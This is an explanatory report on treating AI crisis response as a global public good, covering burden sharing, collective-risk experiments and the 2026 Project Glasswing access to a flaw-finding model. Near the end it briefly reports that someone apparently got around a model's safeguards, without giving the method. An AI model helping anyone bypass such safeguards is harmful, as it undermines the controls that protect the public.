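# AI crisis response as a global public good: who pays, who benefits and how free-riding could be limited

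## How public goods theory describes crisis response

An AI-driven shock is a sudden disruption that artificial intelligence (AI) causes or greatly worsens, and whose effects cross borders. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) consider a small group that engineers a pathogen with AI's help, and a power grid or financial system that fails because the AI controlling it malfunctions. They also consider a simultaneous outage at the main AI providers that stops banks, hospitals and food distribution in every country that depends on those providers. One such event can set off another, as when a cyberattack starts a market panic.

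When someone prevents or contains an AI crisis, countries that paid nothing toward the effort also benefit. Economists call this benefit a global public good because it reaches people in all countries, nobody can exclude a country from it, and one country's benefit does not reduce another's. Free-riding means enjoying the benefit while leaving the cost to others. Burden sharing means dividing the cost among countries, companies or other actors. Governments usually address free-riding within a country through taxation, but no authority can tax the whole world.

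### Prevention, standby capacity, response and recovery

Prevention makes a shock less likely, for example when a company tests a model before release or decides not to release it. Crisis response means detecting, containing and recovering from a shock when prevention fails, and it includes the capacity that somebody has to keep ready beforehand. UNDRR's *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction*, the United Nations glossary for disasters of all kinds, likewise describes good response as dependent on earlier preparation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries on their preparation for AI crises, including whether they have an emergency plan that covers AI and arrangements for agencies to work together, have run exercises with AI scenarios since 2024, and have experience of handling real incidents.

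Different people bear the costs of these activities at different times. Developers pay for much of prevention, before release. Standby capacity costs money every year, even when there is no crisis. Response requires a short period of intense work from whoever has the skills, and victims bear most of the cost of recovery unless someone has agreed to help them. Standby capacity is probably the easiest of these to leave to others, because those who pay for it usually see no result.

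*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that the safety policies of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, concentrate on prevention and neglect response. Even prevention that was 99% reliable would let some failures through. A developer that invests in standby capacity or slows its work bears the cost itself, while everyone, including its competitors, shares the benefit. Mengesha therefore expects systematic underinvestment, but still holds that prevention should take priority for the very worst risks.

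Free-riding cannot explain all of the neglect, because some preparation is nearly free. For example, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends that governments name a lead institution for each class of crisis and check their standing contacts with AI companies, vendors and allied regulators. Yet governments built their response networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID, though they could have built them earlier. Inattention seems to explain that delay better than unwillingness to pay.

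### Which parts of a response are public goods

In 1954, the economist Paul Samuelson gave the modern definition of a public good as one that each person can use without taking anything away from anyone else's use. Economists now call this property non-rivalry. Richard Musgrave added a second test in 1959, excludability, which is whether people can be kept from using the good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry combines the two tests into a table of four types of goods, and a crisis response includes all four.

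| | Rivalrous | Non-rivalrous |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: a week of an expert team's time | Club good: access to a restricted AI model; a warning sent only to members |
| **Non-excludable** | Common resource: a free emergency team that any country may call | Public good: a published software fix; a warning broadcast to all |

A published fix is the clearest public good in the table. One hospital can install it without leaving less for others, and nobody can withhold it after publication. An expert team is in the opposite corner, since engineers who are restoring one country's payment system cannot restore another's in the same week. Access to a restricted model is a club good. Non-members can be excluded, and members can share it without using it up, at least until so many log on that computing power runs short.

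The warning appears twice because the type of good it is depends on how the sender distributes it. The encyclopedia entry gives the similar example of radio, which was a public good until technology let broadcasters shut out people who had not paid. Governments therefore have some choice about which parts of a response to provide as public goods. De Neufville (2021) notes in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of a review written with Seth Baum, that private and group interests are easiest to align when a good is excludable and non-rivalrous, because only those who have paid can use it. This supports running a warning service as a club with fees, but the argument is weaker if a country outside the club, having had no warning, leaves infected machines running that then attack the members.

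### The ten-country example

Suppose ten countries face an AI-driven shock, and spending $1 billion on preparedness would prevent $4 billion in losses. Country A would bear 40% of those losses, and the other nine would share the rest equally. If A pays the full $1 billion, it avoids $1.6 billion in losses and gains $0.6 billion overall. If one of the other nine pays, it avoids only about $0.27 billion and ends up about $0.73 billion worse off. Only A gains by paying alone, and if it does, the other nine avoid $2.4 billion in losses without paying anything.

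Mancur Olson showed in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that an actor gains by providing a shared benefit alone if its share of the total gain is larger than the cost divided by the total gain. In the example, the cost is a quarter of the gain, so the threshold is 25%. A's share is 40%, and every other actor's share is well below the threshold. Olson also observed that the largest member of such a group tends to bear more than its proportionate share of the cost, a result that economists later applied to military alliances.

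A will still buy too little. Suppose a second billion dollars would avoid another $2 billion of losses. The ten countries together would gain a net $1 billion, but A would get back only $0.8 billion, so it stops after the first billion. In general, A stops when another dollar would avoid less than $2.50 of losses across the group, and a small country stops when it would avoid less than $15. The ten together should keep spending until another dollar avoids just one dollar of losses.

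Free-riding is clearest if A drops out and the other nine countries have to manage alone. Each dollar spent on preparedness avoids $4 of losses on average, but the small country that spends it gets only 27 cents of that benefit. If all nine put in a dollar, each gets back $2.40, a profit of $1.40. But a country that keeps its dollar while the other eight pay still receives $2.13. Each of the nine does better by not paying, whatever the others do, so nobody pays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the same problem with two people who each value a radio station at 100 and face a cost of 150. Each would be 25 better off if they split the bill, but they end up with no station.

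### How contributions combine

So far, each dollar has added to a common total, but Jack Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out that many shared benefits do not work that way. His paper *From weakest-link to best-shot* compares the usual summation rule with one in which only the smallest contribution matters and one in which only the largest does. In the table below, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the contributions of *n* countries and *X* is the amount of the good that everyone enjoys.

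| Type of good | What sets the level | Example in a crisis | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ | Money in a recovery fund | Everyone, by an agreed scale |
| Weakest-link | *X* = min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) | Clearing a malicious program from every network | Richer countries, on behalf of the least able |
| Best-shot | *X* = max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) | The first working repair for a flaw | All who benefit, to reimburse the best-placed provider |
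| Threshold | *G* = 1 if *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ ≥ *c*, otherwise *G* = 0 | A response centre with a minimum staff | Enough countries to reach the cost *c* |
| Mutual-restraint | Provided when everyone refrains | Nobody releases a certain dangerous system | Whoever gives up an advantage, perhaps with compensation |

Real cases often lie between these types. In a correction to the first paper, Hirshleifer (1985) gave a formula that connects the summation and weakest-link rules. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. This gives the summation rule when every weight is one, and the weakest-link rule when the smallest contribution has a weight of one and the rest have zero. Defending a shared network plausibly falls between the two, with the most weight on the worst-protected member and some weight on the others.

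Hirshleifer showed that people underprovide weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, and underprovide best-shot goods more. Under the weakest-link rule, a country that cuts its effort below everyone else's itself loses the full amount of the cut, so it cannot free-ride on the others' effort. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* strongly confirmed Hirshleifer's prediction.

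Weakest-link goods have a different problem, which is a lack of trust. Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026) note in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* that players in many experiments have failed to settle on the high contributions that would benefit them all. A player who suspects that someone else will contribute the minimum has reason to do the same. Gudmundsson and Hougaard propose that each player commit in advance to match the lowest contribution among the others. That could work between countries that are able to contribute but doubt one another, but it doesn't help a country without engineers, whose network stays unprotected until someone else pays to protect it.

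The literature seems divided on whether best-shot goods will be supplied. Barrett (2007), in *Why Cooperate?*, sorted global public goods, including asteroid deflection, by the incentives to supply them. AI Impacts (2016), a research group that applied Barrett's scheme to AI, expected asteroid defence to get built because at least one country would probably find it worth doing alone. Hirshleifer's result suggests the opposite. The ten-country example suggests that the answer depends on how the stakes are spread. Country A pays because its 40% of the exposure makes the $1 billion purchase worth $1.6 billion to it. If each country had 10%, each would gain only $0.4 billion from the purchase, so none would make it.

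Countries can sustain a threshold good without enforcement. If each of the ten countries pledges $100 million toward a centre that costs exactly $1 billion, any country that withdraws saves $100 million but loses protection worth at least $267 million. But a country that expects the others to fall short has no reason to contribute, so a promise to refund the money if the total falls short helps considerably. Countries also need to know what the threshold is, because cooperation in laboratory games collapses when players do not, as Mengesha notes.

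In Barrett's scheme, mutual restraint involves no cost sharing because it needs no budget, and the hard part is enforcement. Leaving out cost sharing seems too simple for AI, because a country with a leading developer gives up a great deal by holding back, while a country without one gives up almost nothing. AI Impacts split the problem of safe superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, into two parts. Solving the technical problems of control was a best-shot good. Refraining from a race, and from seizing the benefits for one country, was a mutual-restraint good, which the group thought much harder to supply. The analysis assumed that governments would lead development. Companies lead it today, so a government that promises restraint must also be able to make its companies comply.

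Restraint in AI development may not be a free-riding problem. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI governance with the standard public goods case and leaves open whether it is instead an assurance problem, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it could be sure the other would too. If so, inspection might be enough. But if a country would rather race even against a rival that has stopped, an agreement also needs penalties or payments, and the temptation to race limits how many countries a stable treaty can include.

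### Four ways to divide the bill

If ten countries should buy preparedness together, they still need to decide how much each owes. They could pay according to the benefit they receive, their ability to pay, their responsibility for the harm or their capacity to act. Comparing these principles requires some more invented figures. In the example, A and a second country, B, each have 30% of the group's income, and the other eight countries have 5% each. Developers in B create 80% of the risk, and developers in A create 20%. A has half of the engineers and computing power that a response would use, B has 40%, and the other eight have 1.25% each. Under each principle, the countries would owe the following amounts for the first $1 billion, in millions of dollars.

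| Principle | A | B | Each of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit received | 400 | 67 | 67 |
| Ability to pay | 300 | 300 | 50 |
| Responsibility for the harm | 200 | 800 | 0 |
| Capacity to act | 500 | 400 | 12.5 |
| *Losses avoided, for comparison* | *1,600* | *267* | *267* |

Under the four principles, B would pay between $67 million and $800 million for the same protection. It gains more than it pays only under the benefit principle. Under the other three it would be better off with no preparedness, so it will stay out unless law, reputation or a linked bargain brings it in. A's threats to walk away are hard to believe, because everyone can work out that A would buy the first $1 billion by itself if it had to.

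The benefit principle suits voluntary agreements for this reason. Economists formalize it as the Lindahl tax, which charges each person according to the value they place on a little more of the good. But nobody can observe those values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people will understate them in the hope that others cover the cost. Governments asked how exposed they are would have the same motive to understate their answer. The principle also charges a country for being vulnerable to a danger it did nothing to create.

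Charging those responsible for the crisis avoids that unfairness and gives developers a reason to be careful. But someone has to trace the cause, which may take years, and standby capacity needs money before there is any cause to trace. Ability to pay is the easiest principle to measure, but it doesn't affect how careful anyone is. Relying on the countries most able to act gets the fastest help, but making them pay for it penalises them for training engineers. A sensible arrangement might let the most capable country do the work and assign the cost by one of the other principles.

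### AI safety as a global public good

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, published by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues in March 2025, applies this framework to AI. Its sixteen authors, from Western, Chinese and other institutions, set out a research agenda without recommending particular policies. They argue that markets supply too little safety because a company pays for its own safety measures but cannot capture most of the benefit. They then classify parts of safety work by how contributions combine. Shared standards for assessing safety need broad participation, or developers will move to countries with looser rules. Basic monitoring is a weakest-link problem, because unsafe development anywhere can harm everyone. A breakthrough in proving mathematically that a system behaves as intended would be a best-shot good.

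Public goods theory distinguishes a good from the tools for supplying it. A written procedure for handling incidents is close to a pure public good, since any country can copy it. The specialists who can carry it out are scarce, and one country's use of them can leave another waiting. Publishing good procedures will therefore do little for a country that has no specialists to carry them out.

Blomquist and colleagues raise three difficulties with the framework, which matter to different degrees for crisis response. One is that calling safety a shared concern may dilute the accountability of the few companies and states with real power over it. European practice suggests that this is avoidable. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives AI providers two days to report an incident that seriously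 and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. These duties fall on the providers, even though everyone benefits from an early report. The worry is more serious between countries, where no regulator can assign the duty.

Another difficulty is that some safety research also makes AI more capable, so sharing it may help a rival. Blomquist and colleagues class research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, as hard to separate from capabilities. They class monitoring tools, incident procedures, shutdown mechanisms and access controls as separable. Most of crisis response is separable, which makes it a better candidate for cooperation between rivals than safety research in general. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is compatible with this view,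 naming certain verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as work that competitors can gain from sharing. Evaluations are a doubtful case, however, because Blomquist and colleagues class simple testing protocols as separable but evaluations that need sophisticated AI reasoning as hard to separate.

The framework handles fairness to developing countries least well. These countries fear that safety requirements will slow their use of AI, much as they feared that emissions limits would slow industrialisation. The UN climate convention addressed that earlier fear with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which some countries are expected to do more than others. Most developing countries also depend on American or Chinese technology, as Wilkinson and colleagues observe, and so have little say over how safe it is. Fairness and self-interest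 agree for weakest-link goods, since a rich country protects itself by paying for a poor country's defences, but they can conflict when the good is mutual restraint. A country that has gained little from AI so far has reason to resent being asked to forgo more of it, and promises of later abundance are a poor substitute for taking part in the negotiations.

### Does the language excuse those who create the risk?

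Critics can object that the term "public good" makes an AI disaster sound like an asteroid strike, a shared misfortune that no one caused. If a company releases a dangerous system and ten governments share the cost of containing it, the public has subsidised the company. Worse, a developer that expects a rescue has less reason to spend on prevention.

The theory does not support that arrangement. Protection from a shock is a public good, but the danger a developer imposes on outsiders is a negative externality, like a factory's smoke, and the standard response to pollution is to make the polluter pay. The same event can involve both. In the ten-country example, every country benefits from preparedness, but B still owes 80% of the bill under the responsibility principle. B's government could recover the money from its developers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses the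 related idea of making the AI industry collectively liable for any uncovered catastrophe losses. Careful firms would then have a financial interest in how careless ones behave, although each firm could still leave the policing to others.

Liability cannot cover the full cost of every crisis, so some public money is still needed. A catastrophe may cost more than any company is worth. Criminals may cause the harm with a model that anyone can download, leaving no solvent defendant to sue. Courts also award damages long after the week when the emergency team is needed. In these cases governments need to pay first and recover what they can afterwards.

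The objection is strongest when countries agree to cooperate but postpone deciding who pays. Chatham House proposes something close to this for crisis treaties. Governments would draft the frameworks now and defer hard questions, including burden sharing, until the stage when a treaty is approved and enters into force. That makes drafting easier. But if a shock comes before burden sharing is settled, A will be desperate enough to pay for nearly everything, and B will know that a rule based on responsibility would cost it $800 million. Before the shock, B could not be sure that its own developers would be at fault, so it might have accepted such a rule as protection against other countries' developers.

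## Laboratory games about preventing a shared disaster

In theory, countries can sustain a threshold good without enforcement. Since 2008, researchers have tested this idea by giving small groups real money and asking them to prevent a simulated disaster. Most of these researchers were interested in climate change, but the games are abstract enough to apply to other dangers.

### The collective-risk game

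The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the game in 2008. Six students each receive €40. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common account and then sees what the others paid. If the account reaches €120 by the end, each player takes home whatever they have left. If it falls short, a random draw determines whether they all lose the money they kept. Nobody gets contributions back in either case.

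An equal share of the target was €20 per player, or €2 a round. Milinski and colleagues ran ten groups at each of three loss probabilities.

| Chance of loss if the group falls short | Average take-home if nobody pays | Take-home if everyone pays €20 | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

Groups facing a 10% risk had good reason to miss the target, since gambling left them better off on average. At 50%, paying and gambling were worth the same. The result at 90% is more worrying because half the groups still missed the target, mostly by a small margin, even though paying left everyone five times better off than gambling. A player who skips a payment saves money if someone else makes up the difference, so each player may wait for others to pay until too few rounds remain.

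Players in these games also receive their reward almost immediately. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* describes another experiment by Milinski's team, in which players cooperated less when the reward was a few weeks away, and less still when it went to future generations. Standby capacity for an AI crisis has the same disadvantage of a delayed reward, because governments pay for it years before anyone needs it.

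### Unequal players and non-binding pledges

Unlike Milinski's players, countries do not start out equal. In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) ran the game with 240 students and a 50% chance of loss. To create inequality, they had a computer make the choices in the first three rounds. In equal groups, the computer paid in €2 per player each round. In unequal groups, it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, so the "poor" players had €28 left when they could first choose and the "rich" still had €40. In some groups, players could also make non-binding pledges about how much they would give, once before round 4 and again after round 7.

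| Groups that reached the target | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The equal groups without pledges did better than Milinski's groups at the same risk, probably because of their head start. Each player had already paid €6, so paying enough to reach the target would leave them with €20, while paying nothing more would leave them with €17 on average.

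In the unequal groups, if everyone paid equally from round 4 onwards, the poor players would finish with €14, the same amount they could expect if nobody paid any more. A rich player, however, could pay up to €20 over the remaining rounds without ending up worse off than by gambling. If all three rich players paid €20, the poor would need to pay only €8 each, and everyone would finish with €20.

Rich players in successful groups made up the difference, so that rich and poor had each paid about €20 by the end. In failing groups, the rich paid €12.83 on average and the poor €18.17. The groups already differed in the first free round, when the rich gave €3.17 in groups that later succeeded and €2.06 in those that failed. Early generosity may have encouraged the others, or these players may have been more generous throughout.

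The evidence on pledges is easier to interpret because the experimenters decided which groups could make them. Players mostly kept their pledges, and success among unequal groups rose from two in ten to six in ten. With so few groups, the rise could be chance. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also reports better results when players could communicate, even in culturally mixed groups, but communication did not change the behaviour of genuine free riders.

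*The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) offers an explanation for the effect of inequality. In its experiments, with more than 1,600 participants, groups could benefit from inequality if each contribution added to the reward and the more productive players had more money. If the reward depended on reaching a threshold, unequal money made success less likely, whoever was more productive. Players can divide the cost of reaching a threshold in many ways, and they may disagree about which is fair. The rich may prefer that everyone pay the same amount, and the poor that everyone pay the same proportion. Governments have even more to disagree about because they could divide the cost by benefit, ability to pay, responsibility or capacity to act.

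### Buying private protection

Rich players may also have a way to protect themselves alone. *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations* (Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 7,504 students. Each group of four had two rich players with 120 units of money and two poor players with 80. They could jointly pay 160 units to protect everyone, or any player could pay 60 to protect only themselves. A player with neither kind of protection lost everything they had left.

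Shared protection cost each player 40 units if they split it equally, which made it a better deal for everyone than private protection. Yet 62% of rich players and 32% of poor players bought private protection, which cost a rich player half their money and a poor player three quarters. About 61% of groups paid for shared protection, and in four fifths of those groups at least one player had also bought private protection. Groups finished with an average of 86 units, but could have kept 240 by paying only for shared protection. In the end, 16% of poor players had no protection against the disaster, compared with 6% of rich players.

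Private protection is somewhat like self-insurance, and it makes sense for a player who doubts that the others will pay. A wealthy country might build backup systems for its own banks and hospitals instead of funding an international response team. If several countries do this, they may spend more in total and still leave poorer countries exposed. Early payments predicted success in every country studied, which may be the most useful finding for institutional design. Each extra unit a group contributed in the first round was associated with 11% higher odds of shared protection, although more cooperative groups would also tend to pay early.

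### When nobody knows where disaster begins

In all these games, players knew exactly how much they had to contribute. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested what happens when they do not. In groups of ten, 400 students made proposals and non-binding pledges before a single round of contributions. Each player could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and up to ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips in total, each player lost €15.

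When players knew both the target and the size of the loss, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. When they knew the target but not the size of the loss, which could be from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. Barrett and Dannenberg then told ten other groups that a spinning wheel would set the target between 100 and 200 chips after everyone had paid. Nine of these groups bought so few chips that the loss was certain, and the tenth had only a 7% chance of avoiding it. The ten groups bought 77 chips on average, about half as many as the groups that knew the target. They pledged slightly more than the groups that knew the target, but 82% of players bought fewer chips than they had pledged.

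The reason is that the last chip is worth far more than its price. Suppose the target is 150 chips and nine players have bought 15 each. To reach it, the tenth player also has to buy 15, ten cheap and five expensive, for a total of €6. Stopping at 14 would save that player €1 but lose them €15.

Now suppose the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200, and all ten players plan to buy 20 chips each, which would guarantee that they avoid the disaster. A player who skips the last chip saves €1 but gives up the chip's 5-cent return and makes the disaster one percentage point more likely, which costs another 15 cents on average. The player ends up 80 cents better off, while the other nine each lose 20 cents.

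The same reasoning applies to every expensive chip, so selfish players buy none and the total falls to 100. Disaster is then certain, and a cheap chip costs 10 cents but returns only 5, so they stop buying those too. Real players were less selfish. They most often bought exactly the ten cheap chips, which benefited the group at little personal cost but could not prevent the disaster.

The calculation gives a general rule. Let *X* be one player's loss in a disaster, *W* the width of the range in which the target may lie, *c* the price of an expensive chip and *b* its direct return to the buyer. If the others are buying enough to guarantee safety, the last chip is worth buying only when

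*X*/*W* + *b* ≥ *c*, or equivalently *W* ≤ *X*/(*c* − *b*).

With *X* = 15, *c* = 1 and *b* = 0.05, cooperation should fail once the range is wider than about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, using ranges both narrower and wider than this.

| Target | Value of the last chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who kept their pledges |
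|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 condition each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding disaster. When the range was only ten chips wider, at 140–160, every group failed. The figures for the known target and the widest range match those from 2012, probably because both sets come from the same sessions, so they are not a replication.

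Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) ran an independent test, reported in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, in which 240 people in Australia played a ten-round game in groups of six. Groups that knew the target was $120 had a 90% chance of avoiding disaster on average, while groups told only that it was between $0 and $240 had a 42% chance. Uncertainty was still harmful, but less so than in the one-round game. One reason is that the range started at zero, so every dollar reduced the risk of disaster, while the first 100 chips in Barrett and Dannenberg's game did not. Seeing one another's contributions over ten rounds may also have helped.

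Hurlstone and colleagues gave some groups a more precise estimate of the target halfway through the game. Narrowing the range to $84–$156 did not help. In groups given a range of $108–$132, the average chance of avoiding disaster rose to 61%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Those groups could have eliminated the risk if each member had paid $22, only $2 more than an equal share of the expected target, but just two of the ten groups eliminated it.

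### From students to governments and companies

When researchers change one rule in these experiments and groups start to fail, the change is probably the cause. The direction of the main effects is therefore more trustworthy than their size. Governments have good reason to expect that uncertainty about a threshold will weaken cooperation, but no reason to expect cooperation to fail once the range of possible thresholds reaches a particular width.

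The games probably make cooperation look easier than it is. A player decides alone and spends the experimenter's money, whereas a minister has to persuade colleagues and voters to pay for preventing something that may never happen. Players also read the costs and odds in their instructions, while governments argue about both. Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, made the game a little more like diplomacy by dividing 18 players into six "countries" of three, but this still leaves out most of domestic politics.

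In the usual game, a player who contributes loses only the money paid in, but a frontier developer that delays a product may also lose customers to a competitor that does not. Mokos (2024) found that competition worsened results in a climate game of this kind. Players in the same experiment cooperated more when they had to earn their starting money, which is a small reason for optimism.

Other features of the games may make cooperation look harder than it would be for governments. The stakes are a few tens of euros, and a government might take more care over a serious danger. Players are anonymous strangers who cannot reward or punish each other afterwards, whereas governments deal with one another for decades. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) summarises human experiments in which people who could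 penalise each other took 30–60% less from a shared resource.

Kumar and colleagues also had 41 AI models play six cooperation games. The models came close to the best joint outcome in 64% of weakest-link games, where human players usually settle on low effort, but in only 2.4% of ordinary public goods games. These were fairly small models, so the results are weak evidence about the most capable systems. They suggest that a company or government using AI agents in crisis response should test how those agents cooperate rather than assume they will behave like people.

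### How closely AI resembles the uncertain game

Nobody knows what level of AI capability, or what shortage of safeguards, would lead to disaster. A developer considering another month of testing is in much the same position as a player deciding whether to contribute the last chip. The developer knows only that the testing might reduce the risk a little and that most of the benefit would go to others.

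Mengesha draws the same comparison but attributes the failure of cooperation to players' doubts about what others will do. Those doubts can do harm, but in Barrett and Dannenberg's model a player gains by skipping the last chip even if the other nine are certain to buy theirs. Publishing response plans in advance could reassure actors who distrust one another, but it would not make the last contribution worth its cost. Mengesha also says that cooperation collapses when the consequences are uncertain, but all ten groups in that condition succeeded.

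AI is harder than the game in one respect. Players knew that every target in the range was equally likely, but experts on AI disagree about the odds and about whether a single threshold exists. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, some researchers found that groups did worse when they did not know the odds, while others found no significant difference.

The deadline is uncertain too. In *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* (2020), some groups played without knowing which round would be the last. As the title indicates, players responded more to one another's contributions but also became more polarised in their behaviour. Uncertainty about timing may therefore encourage cooperation in some groups while making the division of costs less even.

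The comparison is weaker when the possible loss is very large. In the game with a target between 100 and 200, the last chip would have been worth buying if each player had stood to lose €95 instead of €15. In an AI catastrophe, a country could lose thousands of times what it saved by neglecting safety. A government that takes the danger seriously may therefore have a selfish reason to be careful even when the threshold is very uncertain. A company's shareholders can lose only what the company is worth, however much damage it causes, so the game may describe developers better than governments.

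Contributions also add up in these games, so a generous player can make up for one who gives little. That is a reasonable model of a fund for emergency teams. But if one developer can cause a disaster by releasing a dangerous system, extra caution by every other developer would not undo the release. The games therefore model restraint poorly in that case, and their results may be too optimistic.

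AI harm may also arrive in stages, and smaller incidents could show where the serious danger begins. But the experiments suggest that a warning changes behaviour only if it is precise, and tests of AI models seem unlikely to locate a danger threshold to within 10%. A warning that precise might come only when the danger is already close.

Governments could instead agree on a limit and penalise anyone who crosses it. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend trade restrictions against countries that stay outside a climate treaty, because joining becomes worthwhile once the penalty exceeds the gain from free-riding. An agreed AI limit might be in the wrong place, but everyone would know where it was and what the penalty was for crossing it. This works only if other countries can detect a violation and are willing to impose the penalty, which may hurt them too.

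Governments can calculate the threshold for some parts of crisis response, so those parts need no such substitute. For example, governments can work out how many engineers a response centre needs to operate day and night, and pledge money towards employing that many. Interim targets may also help. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Milinski's team in which groups that had to reach a first target halfway through were modestly more likely to reach the final one.

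## Repairing flaws that AI finds in software and cryptography

In 2026, AI models began to find security flaws faster than people could repair them. Most countries use the same few operating systems, web browsers and encryption methods. A flaw in any of these can therefore endanger hospitals and banks worldwide, and a single repair can protect all those that install it.

In April, the American company Anthropic let only selected organisations use one of its models because it was so good at finding flaws. In the autumn, Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI reported weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption. Both times, nearly everyone else had to repair flaws that a few American companies had found.

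### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. In the company's own tests, it had found thousands of serious flaws that nobody knew about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to find flaws. The ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, as Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Other developers could therefore produce models with the same ability without trying to.

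Anthropic withheld the model from the public and started Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to it. At launch Anthropic named eleven outside partners, none of them a government. Nine were technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon's cloud business, the hardware makers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, and the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports free software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

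Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software, which anyone may use and modify for free. According to Tech Jack Solutions, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, because companies usually value credits at the price customers would pay rather than the cost of the computing. The credits also introduce large customers to the product. These private benefits help explain why one company would supply so much protection without a treaty or a subsidy.

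By June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It did not name the new partners or their countries, or publish a list of applicants, so outsiders cannot tell which governments and banks asked to join or which ones it turned away.

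Ten days later, the US government showed how fragile such access could be. It ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said officials apparently believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It objected that the method revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

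The order did not cover Mythos Preview, so Glasswing's partners could presumably keep using it. By November, Anthropic had also released newer versions of both suspended models. Still, the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in American export controls. A foreign hospital that relied on such a model for its defence could lose access within hours, and its own government would have no say in the decision.

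### What one flaw costs, and who pays

One of the flaws that Mythos Preview found was in FFmpeg, free software that many other programs use to handle video and audio. The flaw was 16 years old, and more than a million automated test runs had missed it. Several people or organizations have to deal with a flaw like this before users are safe from it.

| Step | Who does the work | Who bears the cost |
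|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A security team running an AI model | The AI company, through credits, or the team's employer |
| Verification | Security specialists and the software's maintainers | Employers and donors, or volunteers in their own time |
| Private disclosure | The finder, who tells the maintainers before the public | The finder |
| Writing the repair | The maintainers | A company, if one owns the software; otherwise often volunteers |
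| Distribution | Every company that builds the software into a product | Those companies |
| Installation | Every organisation that runs the product | Each organisation |

AI has made finding flaws much easier, but verifying, disclosing and patching them still takes people's time. Anthropic acknowledged in June that these later steps had become the bottleneck, and planned to shift its support towards them. Many Glasswing partners were also already using Mythos Preview to write repairs. The software developer Simon Willison had expected an "inevitable barrage of vulnerabilities" and thought getting ahead of it might justify a huge investment of time and money.

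The donations seem small compared with the number of flaws reported. Spread over 10,000 flaws, $4 million comes to $400 each, which might pay a programmer for a day. The comparison is rough, because many of the flaws were in products whose owners can afford to repair them. But a volunteer who maintains a free program has no sales revenue to cover the work, and a tool that sends in twice as many reports doubles that work without bringing in more volunteers.

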